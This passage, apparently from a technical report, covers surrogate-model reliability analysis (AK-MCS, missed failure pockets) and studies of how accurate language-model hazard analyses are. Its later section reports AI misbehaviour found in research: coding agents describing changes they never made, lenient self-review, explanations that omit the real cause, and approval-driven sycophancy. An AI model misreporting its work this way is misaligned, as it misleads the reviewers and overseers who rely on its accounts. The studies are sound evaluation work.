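where $\mathbf g$ lists the results, $K$ holds the covariances between the tested conditions, and $k$ holds those between $x$ and each tested condition. A program usually chooses $m$, $s$ and a separate $\ell$ for each input so as to make the results as likely as possible.

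The formula for $\sigma^2$ does not include the results $\mathbf g$, so once the program has chosen its settings, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the engineer has tested.

### Testing where the sign is in doubt

An engineer needs only the sign of the margin to estimate how often a design fails. *AL-SPCE* (2025) points out that evenly spread tests often miss the critical regions. Many of them also land where the sign is already obvious. *AK-MCS* (Echard, Gayton and Lemaire, 2011) introduced a method that uses the results so far to choose each new test. The name stands for active learning, kriging and Monte Carlo simulation.

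1. The program draws a large random sample of the conditions the design will meet, perhaps a million, without testing them.
2. It tests a dozen or more and fits a Gaussian process.
3. It predicts the margin for the whole sample. The share with a negative prediction is the estimated failure probability.
4. It tests the condition whose sign is least certain, refits the surrogate and repeats.

The measure of certainty is

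$$U(x) = \frac{|\mu(x)|}{\sigma(x)}.$$

In the table, $U$ is 1.3 at −30°C, 1.1 at −40°C and 1.4 at −60°C, so of those three the program would test −40°C next. It stops when every condition in the sample has a $U$ of at least 2. If the surrogate's uncertainty is right, the true margin has the opposite sign only when it lies more than $U$ standard deviations from the prediction, on the side towards zero. For a normal distribution, this has probability $\Phi(-U)$, and $\Phi(-2)$ is 0.023. *AK-MCS-C2* (Jaber, Chabridon and Mougeot, 2026) describes the threshold as roughly 95 per cent correct classification. That figure counts errors in both directions, but an error away from zero leaves the sign unchanged. When the program stops, the probability of a wrong sign is at most 2.3 per cent for the most doubtful condition and much lower for most of the others.

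The method has its roots in Bayesian optimisation, where a program uses a Gaussian process to find the best value of an expensive function. Moustapha, Marelli and Sudret (2021), in *Active learning for structural reliability*, trace one of the first rules for choosing tests back to "expected improvement", a standard rule in that field. To find the radar's lowest margin, an optimiser would test wherever

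$$E\big[\max(0,\; g_{\min} - g(x))\big]$$

is largest, with $g_{\min}$ the lowest margin so far. That is a good way to find out whether the radar can fail at all. Testing where $U$ is smallest traces the border between working and failing, which an engineer needs to know to decide how warm a heater must keep the chip.

### From a million runs to 126

The usual benchmark is the four-branch problem, an invented design with two inputs. The design works when the inputs are in the middle of their range and fails beyond any of four borders. Agrell and Dahl (2020), in *Sequential Bayesian optimal experimental design for structural reliability analysis*, reprint the original comparison, in which plain Monte Carlo simulation used 1,000,000 runs and AK-MCS used 126. If each run took five seconds, Monte Carlo would take 58 days and AK-MCS 11 minutes. *Variance based sensitivity analysis for Monte Carlo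 and importance sampling reliability assessment* (2020) reports that AK-MCS averaged 128 runs over 100 repeats, and a newer variant averaged 68.

Plain Monte Carlo could match the 3 per cent sampling error accepted in the repeats with about 250,000 runs, rather than a million. The reduction in runs is still about 2,000-fold, though this is for a smooth formula with two inputs.

Yeh (2026), in *Inner optimizers in active-learning Kriging reliability analysis*, tested designs with up to 100 inputs. On one 100-input problem, AK-MCS took a median of 688 runs and its estimates were typically within 1 per cent, although only two of the inputs have any effect. On another, where failure depends on the sum of all 100 inputs, two versions that choose several tests at a time from a random sample also came within about 1 per cent, but they used all 1,100 runs they were allowed without meeting the stopping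 rule.

Other ways of choosing the next test did far worse on that problem, despite starting from the same runs and using the same kind of surrogate. Their median estimates ranged from about a third of the true probability to 32 times it. Yeh found a likely reason for the low estimates while studying a simulated truss with 23 bars and ten uncertain inputs. Some programs searched all possible conditions for the test that scored best on a rule favouring likely conditions. They kept testing near the single most likely way to fail, so the surrogate wrongly predicted that much of the remaining failure region was safe. After 200 runs, one such program's estimate was typically 31 per cent of the true failure probability, while AK-MCS's was within about 1 per cent of it. An engineer testing the untraceable battery bracket would do better to choose each test from a random sample of possible conditions.

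Li, Liao and Chen (2025), in *A Kriging-HDMR-based surrogate model with sample pool-free active learning strategy*, deal with many inputs by combining several small surrogates, each with only a few inputs. In its general form, the approach writes the margin as

$$g(x) \approx g_0 + \sum_i g_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} g_{ij}(x_i, x_j) + \dots$$

and drops the later terms. They report accurate results at low cost. Like covering arrays, this assumes that few inputs interact at once, which may not hold for an untraceable design.

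### Reading the map

Once the surrogate fits well, the engineer can plot the conditions under which it predicts the design will fail. In the sensitivity analysis, two radars with almost identical indices had differently shaped failure regions, one square and one triangular. A surrogate might show the shape of a radar's failure region after a hundred tests instead of thousands. The engineer can also calculate Sobol indices from the surrogate without further tests, and a very long $\ell$ for an input suggests that the input has little effect.

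Separate pockets of failure may have separate causes, so it helps to count them. A program can put two failing points in the same pocket if a chain of neighbouring points, all predicted to fail, connects them. The count can change as the surrogate's fit improves. *Reliability analysis of arbitrary systems based on active learning* (2023), which groups promising test points into clusters, notes that the number of clusters depends on the current fitted borders. If two pockets look separate, a few real tests along the line between them can show whether they are.

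A program can also fit a simple rule to the surrogate's predictions. A decision tree, which splits the conditions by one input at a time, might return "cold above 0.88 and vibration above 0.91" for the radar with the square region. The true limits are both 0.9, so this rule covers 90 per cent of the failures, but 17 per cent of the conditions it flags are harmless. Symbolic regression instead searches for a short formula, such as "cold plus vibration exceeds 1.86".

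A Gaussian process of this kind produces smooth borders, so the square's corner comes out rounded and both rules may fit the border about equally well. Two tests can distinguish them. Only the square rule predicts a failure with cold and vibration both at 0.91, and only the sum rule predicts one with cold at 0.99 and vibration at 0.88.

### Rules that fit and causes

A rule can fit every test and still be wrong about the cause. Suppose engineers had fitted a surrogate to Thompson's tone circuit by varying the frequency of a square wave. They would have found an accurate rule, that the output is low below 1.6 kHz and high above 4.5 kHz. But Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit times each high pulse. In an even square wave, a pulse lasts half a cycle, so "below 1.6 kHz" and "pulses longer than 312 microseconds" describe the same tests. The two descriptions differ for a 1 kHz tone with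 50-microsecond pulses, to which the circuit should respond as it does to 10 kHz. In the remote stop control, a signal distorted in that way would halt the machine, and the frequency rule would not explain why.

The rule about frequency describes the surrogate's fit. Before treating a rule as a hypothesis about a cause, an engineer should be able to vary its inputs separately and derive a prediction that the fit did not already contain. If cold and vibration make the radar drop out by shifting the frequency at which the layout works, retuning the incoming signal should restore the radar, whereas it should have no effect if the cause is a cracked joint. A rule isn't worth testing this way if its inputs change each time the engineer refits the surrogate from new starting tests.

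A rule that only describes the fit can still be useful. The maker could print "do not use below −25°C" in the manual without knowing the cause, if real tests confirm the limit on aged chips as well as new ones.

### A pocket that no run has hit

Suppose a pocket of failure fills 1 part in 10,000 of the possible conditions. The chance that 300 random tests hit it at least once is

$$1 - 0.9999^{300} \approx 0.03,$$

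so they miss it about 97 per cent of the time. With cold and vibration on scales from 0 to 1, the pocket could be a square 0.01 wide. Suppose that the nearest test is 0.03 away, that all the tests nearby gave margins of about 6 decibels, and that $\ell$ is 0.3. The correlation with the nearest test is 0.995. With $s$ at 4 decibels as before, that test alone brings the standard deviation down to 0.4 decibels, and $U$ is 15. By the surrogate's own figures, the chance of a failure there is less than 1 in $10^{50}$, although the radar fails there every time.

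More rounds of AK-MCS would not help much. About 100 of the million sampled conditions would lie in the pocket, but the program tests the conditions with the smallest $U$, so it would keep testing near borders it has already found. With ten inputs, a pocket of this size could still span 40 per cent of the range of every input, because $0.4^{10}$ is about 1 in 10,000.

The importance of the omission depends on the claimed failure rate. If the radar already fails in 1 per cent of conditions, the pocket raises that only to 1.01 per cent, though it may be a more dangerous kind of failure. If the maker claims one failure in a million, the pocket alone makes the failure rate at least 100 times higher than claimed.

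Surrogates have missed much larger regions. Jaber and colleagues tried AK-MCS on a two-input problem where scattered islands of failure make up 7.3 per cent of cases. It stopped after a median of 409 runs because every $U$ had passed 2, but it had missed whole islands, so its estimate was 25.7 per cent too low. Plain Monte Carlo with 409 runs would have had a standard error of about 18 per cent and no bias towards low estimates, so the engineer would usually have done better without a surrogate.

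Yeh measured how often this happens on four benchmark designs, each with four known failure regions. In 198 of 1,660 runs of the competing programs, the surrogate gave at least one region less than half its true probability, and all 198 runs underestimated the total probability of failure. Most of them ran out of tests before meeting the stopping rule, so an engineer would at least have had a warning. But 17 met the rule with totals 11 to 62 per cent too low. These were about 3.5 per cent of the 487 runs that met it, a rough rate because the 17 came from only seven combinations of problem and starting tests.

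Several methods run more tests in unexplored areas. *Balancing the exploration-exploitation trade-off in active learning for surrogate model-based reliability analysis* (2025) treats exploring new areas and refining known borders as competing goals. Finding all the failure regions in the four-branch problem requires early exploration. *Failure Probability Estimation and Detection of Failure Surfaces via Adaptive Sequential Decomposition* (2023) divides the space of conditions into triangles with a test at each corner, and tracks the probability that lies outside them. On the four-branch problem, the probability outside the triangles was negligible after 100 tests, and the estimated failure probability after 200 was about 9 per cent too low. The method would still miss a pocket of failures inside a triangle whose three corners are safe.

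Jaber and colleagues instead correct the stated uncertainty. Their program predicts each test from all the others and compares the errors with the standard deviations. If the errors are larger than the standard deviations imply, it widens the predictions. It then calculates a lower and an upper bound on the failure probability. On the scattered islands, this brought the median estimate to within 1 per cent of the true value, using 525 to 541 runs. The islands were large enough for tests to hit some of them and reveal how uneven the margin was. If the only irregularity is a single pocket that no test has reached, the errors will look normal and the program will not widen its predictions.

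A surrogate can also miss failures that are extremely rare. If a design fails once in ten million uses, a random sample of a million conditions will usually contain no failures. Moustapha and colleagues compared 39 strategies on 20 problems and recommend combining surrogates with more advanced sampling methods, some of which move towards the failure region in stages.

### An opaque approximation of an opaque design

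One fair objection is that a surrogate only replaces one opaque design with another. A Gaussian process fitted to 300 tests with 20 inputs is a sum of 300 weighted bumps in 20 dimensions, which is no easier to understand than the radar's chip.

The team can use a surrogate model to decide what to test without having to read the model, though it won't explain the microreactor's channels. If each test of the microreactor takes an hour, 300 tests take 12.5 days and a million would take 114 years. With a surrogate, the team can predict in a minute which of a million conditions would be safe with colder coolant, then run the 20 most doubtful ones on the real reactor. If a prediction is wrong, the team loses a few hours, and the test result improves the next fit.

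This reply is convincing near a known border, where the team knows which predictions to check, but much weaker for the large areas that the surrogate predicts are safe. For designs whose failure regions nobody knows in advance, Yeh suggests checking how well the tests cover the conditions, or running independent validation tests, but did not try either.

The $3/n$ bound applies only if the validation tests are random. Ruling out a failure pocket that covers 1 in 10,000 cases takes 30,000 tests, as many as the team would have needed without a surrogate.

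## How accurate AI-written hazard analyses are

A language model can draft an FMEA worksheet or a set of loss scenarios in about a minute, without testing the design. In *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support*, Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 papers from 2023 to 2026 on language models in safety engineering, including 29 on FMEA, 10 on fault trees and 10 on STPA. They conclude that models quickly produce useful suggestions but miss rare hazards and repeat themselves. Most of the measurements come from models of 2023 to 2025, which stronger models have since replaced, so the figures are best read as a record of how earlier models performed.

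### STPA of a water heater

Diemert and Weber (2023), in *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?*, gave the January 2023 version of ChatGPT a description of a water heater. A controller switches a heating element on and off, and the hazard is that water leaves the tank at more than 90°C. They then asked it about STPA's types of unsafe control action, such as whether turning on the heater too early could cause the hazard. Two other, more complex versions of the heater added valves and a second feedback loop.

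The two researchers, both experienced with STPA, judged every word of the 78 answers. They found something correct and useful in 64 per cent of the answers and something wrong in 59 per cent, so at least 18 answers contained both. By word count, about 35 per cent of the text was useful, 27 per cent was wrong, and the rest was correct but not useful.

One question was whether opening the inflow valve too early could overheat the water. ChatGPT correctly answered no, but wrongly explained that the inflow does not affect the temperature of the water leaving the tank. Cold water flowing in cools the tank, so an analyst who believed the explanation could overlook the danger of closing that valve while the heater is on.

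The share of wrong words rose from 11 per cent for the simplest heater to 17 per cent for the second and 36 per cent for the third, which was still a very simple machine. Diemert and Weber asked ChatGPT about each possible unsafe control action in turn, so their experiment shows how well it could judge a suggested hazard, but not whether it would have identified the hazard unprompted.

*Using ChatGPT for STPA* (2024), a set of slides from an MIT workshop, describes a more open request. A user uploaded the STPA Handbook and asked ChatGPT for the losses and hazards of a communications satellite. None of the hazards it proposed complied with the Handbook. One was a malfunction of the thermal control system, which is a cause rather than a state of the whole system.

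Siddique (2026) reports in *The Competence Shadow* that Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas found in 2024 that experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions GPT-4 generated. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for an STPA of a car's automatic emergency brake and of a system that manages electricity demand. They warn that ChatGPT may be too unreliable to use without human intervention.

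### A score of 98 per cent

Raeisdanaei, Kim and colleagues (2025) report much better results in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA*. They gave GPT-4o a diagram of an aircraft's wheel brakes and asked it for 50 unsafe control actions and 50 loss scenarios. Annotators familiar with STPA marked 39 of the unsafe control actions and 49 of the loss scenarios as correct and useful.

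The second figure is too high. The prompt's list of hazards included some from other systems in the Handbook, such as a satellite and a nuclear power plant, and 22 of the 50 scenarios were linked to those. One reads "Satellite communication error prevents scientific data collection", which is irrelevant to designing brakes. Raeisdanaei and colleagues define a scenario as incorrect if it does not relate to the system or its environment, yet the annotators marked all 22 as correct and useful. Counting them as incorrect lowers the score to 27 out of 50, or 54 per cent. Some of the others are doubtful too. The causes in the first four scenarios are an autopilot, a broken wing, a taxiing system and a ground-proximity system, and none of these scenarios mentions the brakes.

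### HAZOP, product risks and fault trees

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and compared their worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four scored above 86 per cent for similarity to the experts' text, but only 19 to 37 per cent of the models' scenarios were valid. That is hardly better than the 10 to 30 per cent that Pasman and Rogers report for an early attempt to automate HAZOP with fixed rules.

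Gemini generated the most scenarios, an average of 34.3 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate, only about 13 of those would be worth a team's time. Most of the suggested safeguards were procedures, such as telling an operator to check something, rather than changes to the equipment.

In *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), Collier, Gruss and Abrahams asked models to list failure modes, fill in FMEA tables and suggest safeguards for six consumer products. According to Siddique's summary, the models were adequate at thinking of hazards but struggled with risk assessments that depend on numbers. This is to be expected, since an occurrence score should come from failure records. Siddique also cites *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), a benchmark in *Safety Science*, which found that performance differed widely between categories of hazard. A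 model with a good average score could therefore still do badly in one category.

Siddique describes a tool by Shentu and Trapp that suggests further causes while a person draws a fault tree. Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed ten fault-tree papers, most of which rely mainly on prompting. They consider prompting suitable for early ideas but not sufficient by itself for regulated products.

### Several readings just below their limits

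Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, tested whether models notice hazards that come from a combination of conditions. The models received sensor readings from a building and had to decide whether anyone should act. For substances with similar effects on the body, safety specialists add up the exposures:

$$E = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{C_i}{L_i},$$

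where $C_i$ is the concentration of substance $i$ and $L_i$ is its limit. If $E$ is greater than 1, the combination is a concern even when every substance is below its own limit. In one of Iqbal's examples, carbon monoxide is at 80 per cent of its limit, carbon dioxide at 82, fine particles at 80 and organic vapours at 81, so $E$ is 3.23.

Iqbal tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek, Kimi and Llama 3.1 8B, none of which was among the strongest models at the time. In 20 scenarios with several raised readings, the models typically listed each reading as within its limit and concluded that the environment was safe. When a single reading exceeded its limit, even by 1 per cent, they almost always noticed.

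The figures behind this finding are less reliable than they look. Iqbal's abstract reports no warnings in the combined scenarios, but DeepSeek scored 0.592 out of 1 there for recommending suitable actions. The automatic scoring also gave Gemini zero for comparing the readings with their limits in those scenarios, although Iqbal says all five models did this. Iqbal checked 30 of the answers by hand and agreed with the scoring every time, which is hard to reconcile with the zero. The sum is also questionable, because the carbon dioxide limit comes from a ventilation standard and the carbon monoxide limit from a list of levels immediately dangerous to life. Iqbal recommends that an industrial hygienist check the scenarios.

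The car radar in the HALT example has the same kind of hazard, since it failed under cold and vibration together but could survive each alone. A model that compared each condition with its own limit would pass the radar. A programmer could fix the stuffy-room problem with one line of code that calculates $E$, but nobody has a formula for how cold and vibration combine inside an untraceable chip.

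### What a score measures

Siddique argues that hazard analysis cannot have benchmarks like those for programming, where code either passes its tests or fails. The right severity rating for a hazard depends on where people use the product. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Nobody can check before release that a list of hazards is complete, and experienced engineers draw different fault trees for the same system.

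Researchers often score a model's output against an expert's list, which counts a real hazard as a mistake if the expert missed it. The members of Shebl's second hospital team knew the work, but they would have scored only 34 per cent against the first team's list, which included 17 of the 50 failures they identified.

Even the STPA Handbook has gaps. Raeisdanaei and colleagues asked GPT-4o which of the Handbook's hazards could lead to which losses. In the radiation therapy example, the model linked eight pairs, only four of which were in the Handbook. The other four were counted as errors, but one of them linked exposing a non-patient to radiation with physical injury to a patient or non-patient, which is plainly right.

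Similarity to an expert's wording is an even weaker test. Suppose the expert writes "cooling valve fails closed and reactor overheats" and the model writes "cooling valve fails open and reactor overheats". If $P$ is the share of the model's words that match the expert's, and $R$ the share of the expert's words that match the model's, a common measure of similarity is

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Six of the seven words match, so $F_1$ is 86 per cent for a scenario that is physically backwards. Lee, Park and colleagues may have measured similarity differently, but their worksheets also show that wording can be similar even when the content is invalid.

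In *Trust at Your Own Peril*, Topcu, Husain and colleagues (2025) studied AI-written specifications rather than hazard analyses. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude to write 52 passages for a hypothetical military ground vehicle and compared these with an expert team's documents. On a similarity scale from 0 to 1, Claude's passages scored 0.0003 with one set of prompts and 0.9932 with the next. The new prompts differed mainly in fixing the length of each answer.

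Topcu and colleagues then read the most similar passages and found three kinds of divergence. The first was detailed requirements that came too early. For the vehicle's environmental attributes, the experts required it to comply with environmental laws and treaties, whereas Claude required it to work from −20 to 60°C and in sandstorms. The second was unsupported numbers. The experts allowed at most $0.6 million per vehicle, while Claude's figure was $383 million. Claude also gave $25 million as the cost of owning the whole fleet, less than a tenth of its own price for one vehicle. The third was unnecessary detail, such as an arbitrary number of hours the vehicle had to run without resupply.

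An invented occurrence score in an FMEA worksheet is much harder for a reader to notice than an obvious error, such as a ground vehicle that costs more than a fighter jet.

### Known hazards and new designs

The test systems in these studies include a water heater, aircraft brakes, an emergency brake and a satellite, and engineers can explain how all of them work. *Can AI Analyze Risks Better than Professional Risk Analysts?* (Society for Risk Analysis, 2025) says that Collier and colleagues' six products were of commonly recalled types, so their dangers are on public record. A model can do well on such systems by repeating hazards that people have already described. Raeisdanaei and colleagues acknowledge that their Handbook examples may have been in GPT-4o's training data. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing on unpublished or newly built cases, though they note that a model could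 still have learned something related.

A model's recall of known hazards is useful even for a design whose workings reviewers cannot trace. The microreactor team needs a list of the ways narrow channels clog and corrode, and a model could write one immediately. But the model cannot tell from recalled knowledge which channel in a new layout will trap unreacted liquid. That knowledge could also mislead it into writing "no effect" beside a cell whose output connects to nothing, as a human analyst normally would.

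Researchers could measure how much a model relies on recall by disguising the system. In the falsification experiment with the simulated car, a language model needed far more simulations when it had only numbered inputs and scores. Researchers could repeat the water heater study in a similar way, with the parts renamed A, B and C. Diemert and Weber deliberately chose a system they could describe in common words, and they expect that specialist terms might make the answers worse.

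Wrong suggestions also take longer to reject when reviewers cannot trace how a design works. A process engineer can reject the backwards cooling valve in seconds, but the microreactor team would have to run a test. If 19 to 37 per cent of the scenarios were valid, as in the HAZOP study, the team would test about two to four false ones for every valid one. At an hour per test, checking every scenario is practical for a worksheet of 34 but not for one of several thousand.

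A fairer test of a model's ability to analyse new designs would use a new untraceable design with known answers. Thompson's circuit is a poor choice because so many people have written about its unconnected cells. An engineer could instead evolve another circuit of 100 cells, force each cell to 0 and then to 1, and record the effect on the output. The engineer would then give the model the wiring diagram and ask it to predict which of the 200 faults upset the output.

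Siddique's objections do not apply to this part of the analysis, because each fault either disrupts the output or doesn't. The researchers should still report the share of harmful faults that the model identified separately from the share of harmless ones. If 32 cells matter, as in Thompson's circuit, and both faults in each of them are harmful, a worksheet with "no effect" in every row is correct for 68 per cent of the faults but identifies none of the harmful ones.

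## When the AI that made the design also writes its hazard analysis

The models in those studies analysed systems that others had designed. A company whose AI system designs a product may well ask the same system for the hazard analysis, since that system already has the files. For the home battery, the AI system built the simulated battery, chose the score and ran the search that produced the charging network. Its analysis could include the facts that no simulated cell ever aged and that several rejected networks overheated cells when the fan started late. Reviewers who receive only the finished network do not have this information.

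Much of it is a record, though, and the maker can hand over the simulator's settings and the search logs without asking for anybody's opinion of them. An analysis would add the designer's reasons. There is some evidence that models can explain their own choices better than an outsider can. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked 18 models to make two-way judgements, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and to explain them. Other models then predicted the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, with and without its explanation. The measure is the share of wrong predictions that the explanation puts right,

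$$G = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}},$$

where $A$ is the predictors' accuracy. $G$ ranged from 11 to 37 per cent, and the models' own explanations helped more than explanations by other models, even stronger ones. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the same advantage for models trained to describe their internal workings. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that such explanations help people too, although the size of the benefit depended strongly on how they altered the questions.

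These studies are about a model's own answers. The AI system that ran the battery search has reasons for the score it chose, but it did not choose the network's weights individually, so it may understand them no better than a reviewer. The case for self-analysis is stronger when a language model writes the design directly, as it does with software.

Studies of software also provide evidence about how accurately AI systems describe what they produce. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Gong, Pinna and colleagues, 2026) compared 23,247 sets of code changes with the descriptions that AI agents wrote for them. Its scoring flagged a serious mismatch in 1.7 per cent, ranging from 0.4 per cent for the agent Devin to 8.7 per cent for GitHub Copilot. The true rate is probably higher, because the scoring caught only 55 per cent of the clear mismatches in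 a sample that people checked by hand. Among 432 descriptions that people judged partly or wholly wrong, the most common fault was claiming a change that the agent had not made. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) is more favourable, finding that agents' descriptions generally match their code.

An inaccuracy rate of a few per cent would be respectable for a hazard analysis, but a rate measured on an agent's descriptions of its code changes may not carry over, because a hazard analysis has to cover what the product might do and not just what the agent did.

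### Blind spots that the designer and the analyst share

A shared blind spot is a hazard that two analysts are both likely to miss for the same reason. If the AI system left ageing out of its simulator because it never considered ageing, it will probably leave it out of the hazard analysis too, so the omission that caused the hazard will also hide it.

Models are also lenient about their own work. In *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026), Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues had models write software fixes and then rate them. When a model rated fixes in a new conversation, it scored a working fix above a broken one about 99 per cent of the time. When it rated a fix in the same response that it wrote it in, the figure fell to 89 per cent. More reasoning did not reliably help. Telling the model that it had written the fix had little effect by itself, so a maker should start a new conversation for the hazard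 analysis but need not hide who made the design. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) similarly reports that models corrected errors from an outside source but missed identical errors in their own output.

A new conversation helps only with errors that the model can recognise. Another company's model may miss the same errors, because models from different companies make many of the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, against 33 per cent if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often, even after allowing for whether the same company made them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also finds that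 models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable.

Models also tend to make similar errors in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The average correlation between two models was 0.77, while for human forecasters it is typically 0.1 to 0.3. The exam and forecasting results resemble those of Knight and Leveson's experiment, in which separately written programs failed together far more often than expected by chance, although neither task is a hazard analysis. A person with experience of old batteries would probably be a more useful second analyst than another model.

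### Explanations that leave out the real cause

An AI system's account of its design can be plausible and still omit what produced the design. Researchers test for such omissions by adding a hint to a question and checking whether a model that follows the hint mentions it. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites results in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) calls the evidence for unfaithful reasoning extensive.

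Another test is to delete one step of the stated reasoning and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) reports that the answer changed less than 18 per cent of the time for general-purpose models such as GPT-5.4, but 74 to 88 per cent of the time on five of six tasks for o4-mini, a model trained to reason. A low figure is weaker evidence than it seems that a model did not use its stated steps, because the model may have used a step and still had enough other reasons to reach the same answer.

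Mayne and colleagues' overall results favour self-explanation, but they found that 5 to 15 per cent of explanations misled every predictor. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of swerving into four women. It explained that it was following a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the sexes were swapped.

The equivalent for the battery would be an analysis that attributes the winning network's success to "smooth control of the current" when the network won by exploiting an error in the simulator's fan. A reviewer who believed the explanation would not think to check the fan.

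### Training that rewards approval

Developers train many models on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like. *Lie to Me* calls sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, pervasive in models trained this way. A maker who asks for a hazard analysis usually hopes to sell the product, so a short list of manageable risks is more welcome than a list that requires another month of tests.

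The evidence that this affects hazard analyses is indirect. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) examines cases where a model's alignment training, which is meant to make it safe and helpful, conflicts with sticking to a source text. In 65 per cent of the reasoning it classifies for a Claude Sonnet model, the model justified departing from the source, typically on the grounds that the source was misinformation. GPT-4o more often departed from the source without mentioning it. These results show that training can override an instruction, but not that it makes a model leave out hazards.

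Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mainly had trouble putting complicated reasoning into words. When the task was to predict people's incomes, the models' explanations were most misleading about education and occupation. This suggests that the models weren't hiding embarrassing reasons, since their explanations should then have been most misleading about sex and race.

Reviewers can discourage false claims if they have something to compare them with. In Gong and colleagues' study, projects accepted 28 per cent of code changes whose descriptions did not match the code, and 80 per cent of the others. Part of that gap may reflect worse code, but reviewers could check the descriptions by reading the code. They cannot check claims about an untraceable design that way, so training a model on their approval would do little to discourage omissions.

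### A reviewer who starts from an AI draft

Makers usually plan to have a person check the AI's analysis. Siddique argues that this can find fewer hazards than the person would have found alone, and calls the effect the "competence shadow". Suppose an AI finds a share $a$ of the hazards and a person working alone finds a share $h$. In his model, a person who starts from the AI's draft keeps everything the AI found but becomes worse at finding the rest, so the total share found is

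$$Q = a + (1-a)\,s\,t\,h.$$

Here $s$ is the share of the person's ability that survives reading the draft, and $t$ is the effect of a shorter schedule. Siddique builds $s$ from three assumptions. The draft's categories put a fifth of the hazards out of mind (0.8), the reviewer spends 70 per cent of the effort checking the draft and only the rest looking for omissions (0.3), and the reviewer drops 30 per cent of the findings that the AI did not share (0.7). Multiplied together, these give 0.168. With $t = 0.6$, $a = 0.65$ and $h = 0.85$,

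$$Q = 0.65 + 0.35 \times 0.168 \times 0.6 \times 0.85 \approx 0.68,$$

against 0.85 for the person alone.

Siddique says that nobody has measured these values in safety engineering, so 0.68 illustrates the argument and is not a finding. Most of the loss comes from the assumption about time spent on checking, which lowers $Q$ from 0.89 to 0.72. The formula can also show what an experiment would need to measure. If the AI finds 65 per cent of the hazards, its draft does harm when $s \times t$ is below 0.67, meaning that the reviewer has lost more than a third of their ability to find what the draft omits. With Siddique's values, $s \times t$ is 0.10.

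Two of his printed results need correcting. He says that the AI must find at least 74 per cent of the hazards for the draft to do no harm, but his own formula gives

$$a \ge \frac{h(1-st)}{1-sth} = \frac{0.85 \times 0.8992}{0.9143} \approx 0.84.$$

An AI that found 74 per cent would bring the total to only 0.76. So on his assumptions, starting from an AI draft is safe only if the AI is nearly as good as the person.

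He also gives 0.88 for people and an AI who work separately and then combine their lists. That formula is

$$Q = 1 - \rho m - (1-\rho)(1-h)^k(1-a),$$

where $k$ is the number of people and $\rho m = 0.3 \times 0.4 = 0.12$ is the share of hazards that everybody misses through shared blind spots. The 0.88 is for three people, and he compares it with 0.85 for one. With one person the formula gives 0.84, less than that person would find without the AI. Combining two lists cannot remove hazards from either, so the formula must have lowered the person's own score when it added the blind spots. It does not provide a fair comparison of the two ways of working.

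Experiments in medicine support the general worry that wrong AI advice can mislead reviewers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced radiologists' correct ratings fell from 82 to 46 per cent, and inexperienced radiologists' from 80 to 20 per cent. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which correct AI advice greatly improved decisions, but wrong advice made them less accurate than decisions made without advice.

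Both experiments tested wrong advice, but Siddique's model is about missing advice. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* calls the resulting mistakes omission errors, where people fail to act because the AI did not prompt them to. To test his model, researchers could give engineers a draft with known gaps and count how many they filled.

### An STPA of the analysis tool

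An AI tool that writes hazard analyses can have hazards of its own. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues built such a tool, Constitutional Meta-STPA, and used it to analyse itself (*Who Analyses the Analyser?*, 2026). In this tool, a language model proposes the losses, hazards and control structure of a system. An ordinary program then creates a slot for each combination of a command and a type of unsafe control action, and the model must fill the slot or explain why the combination doesn't apply.

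In the analysis of the tool itself, the controllers included the language model, the program that checks its output, and the engineer on call. The hazards included sending out a report with unresolved errors and someone tampering with the system description to steer the analysis. Tetteh and colleagues wrote 29 rules for the tool, its "constitution". Of these, 21 cover how to write an analysis, such as giving every safety constraint a measurable limit, and 8 cover how to run the tool, such as logging every call to the model.

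Tetteh and colleagues then searched the tool's analysis of itself for words that matched each rule. Two Claude models together matched 18 of the 21 writing rules and all 8 running rules, while GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini together matched 12 and 3. The researchers take this as evidence that a strong model can recover the rules from the tool's design. But the prompt for those runs already contained all the rules. The weaker GPT pair matched more rules when given none of them, with 14 writing rules and 6 running rules.

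A separate test used 20 requests designed to provoke faults such as invented citations. Adding the 21 writing rules to the prompt made the tool write much more carefully, raising its average safety score from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2.

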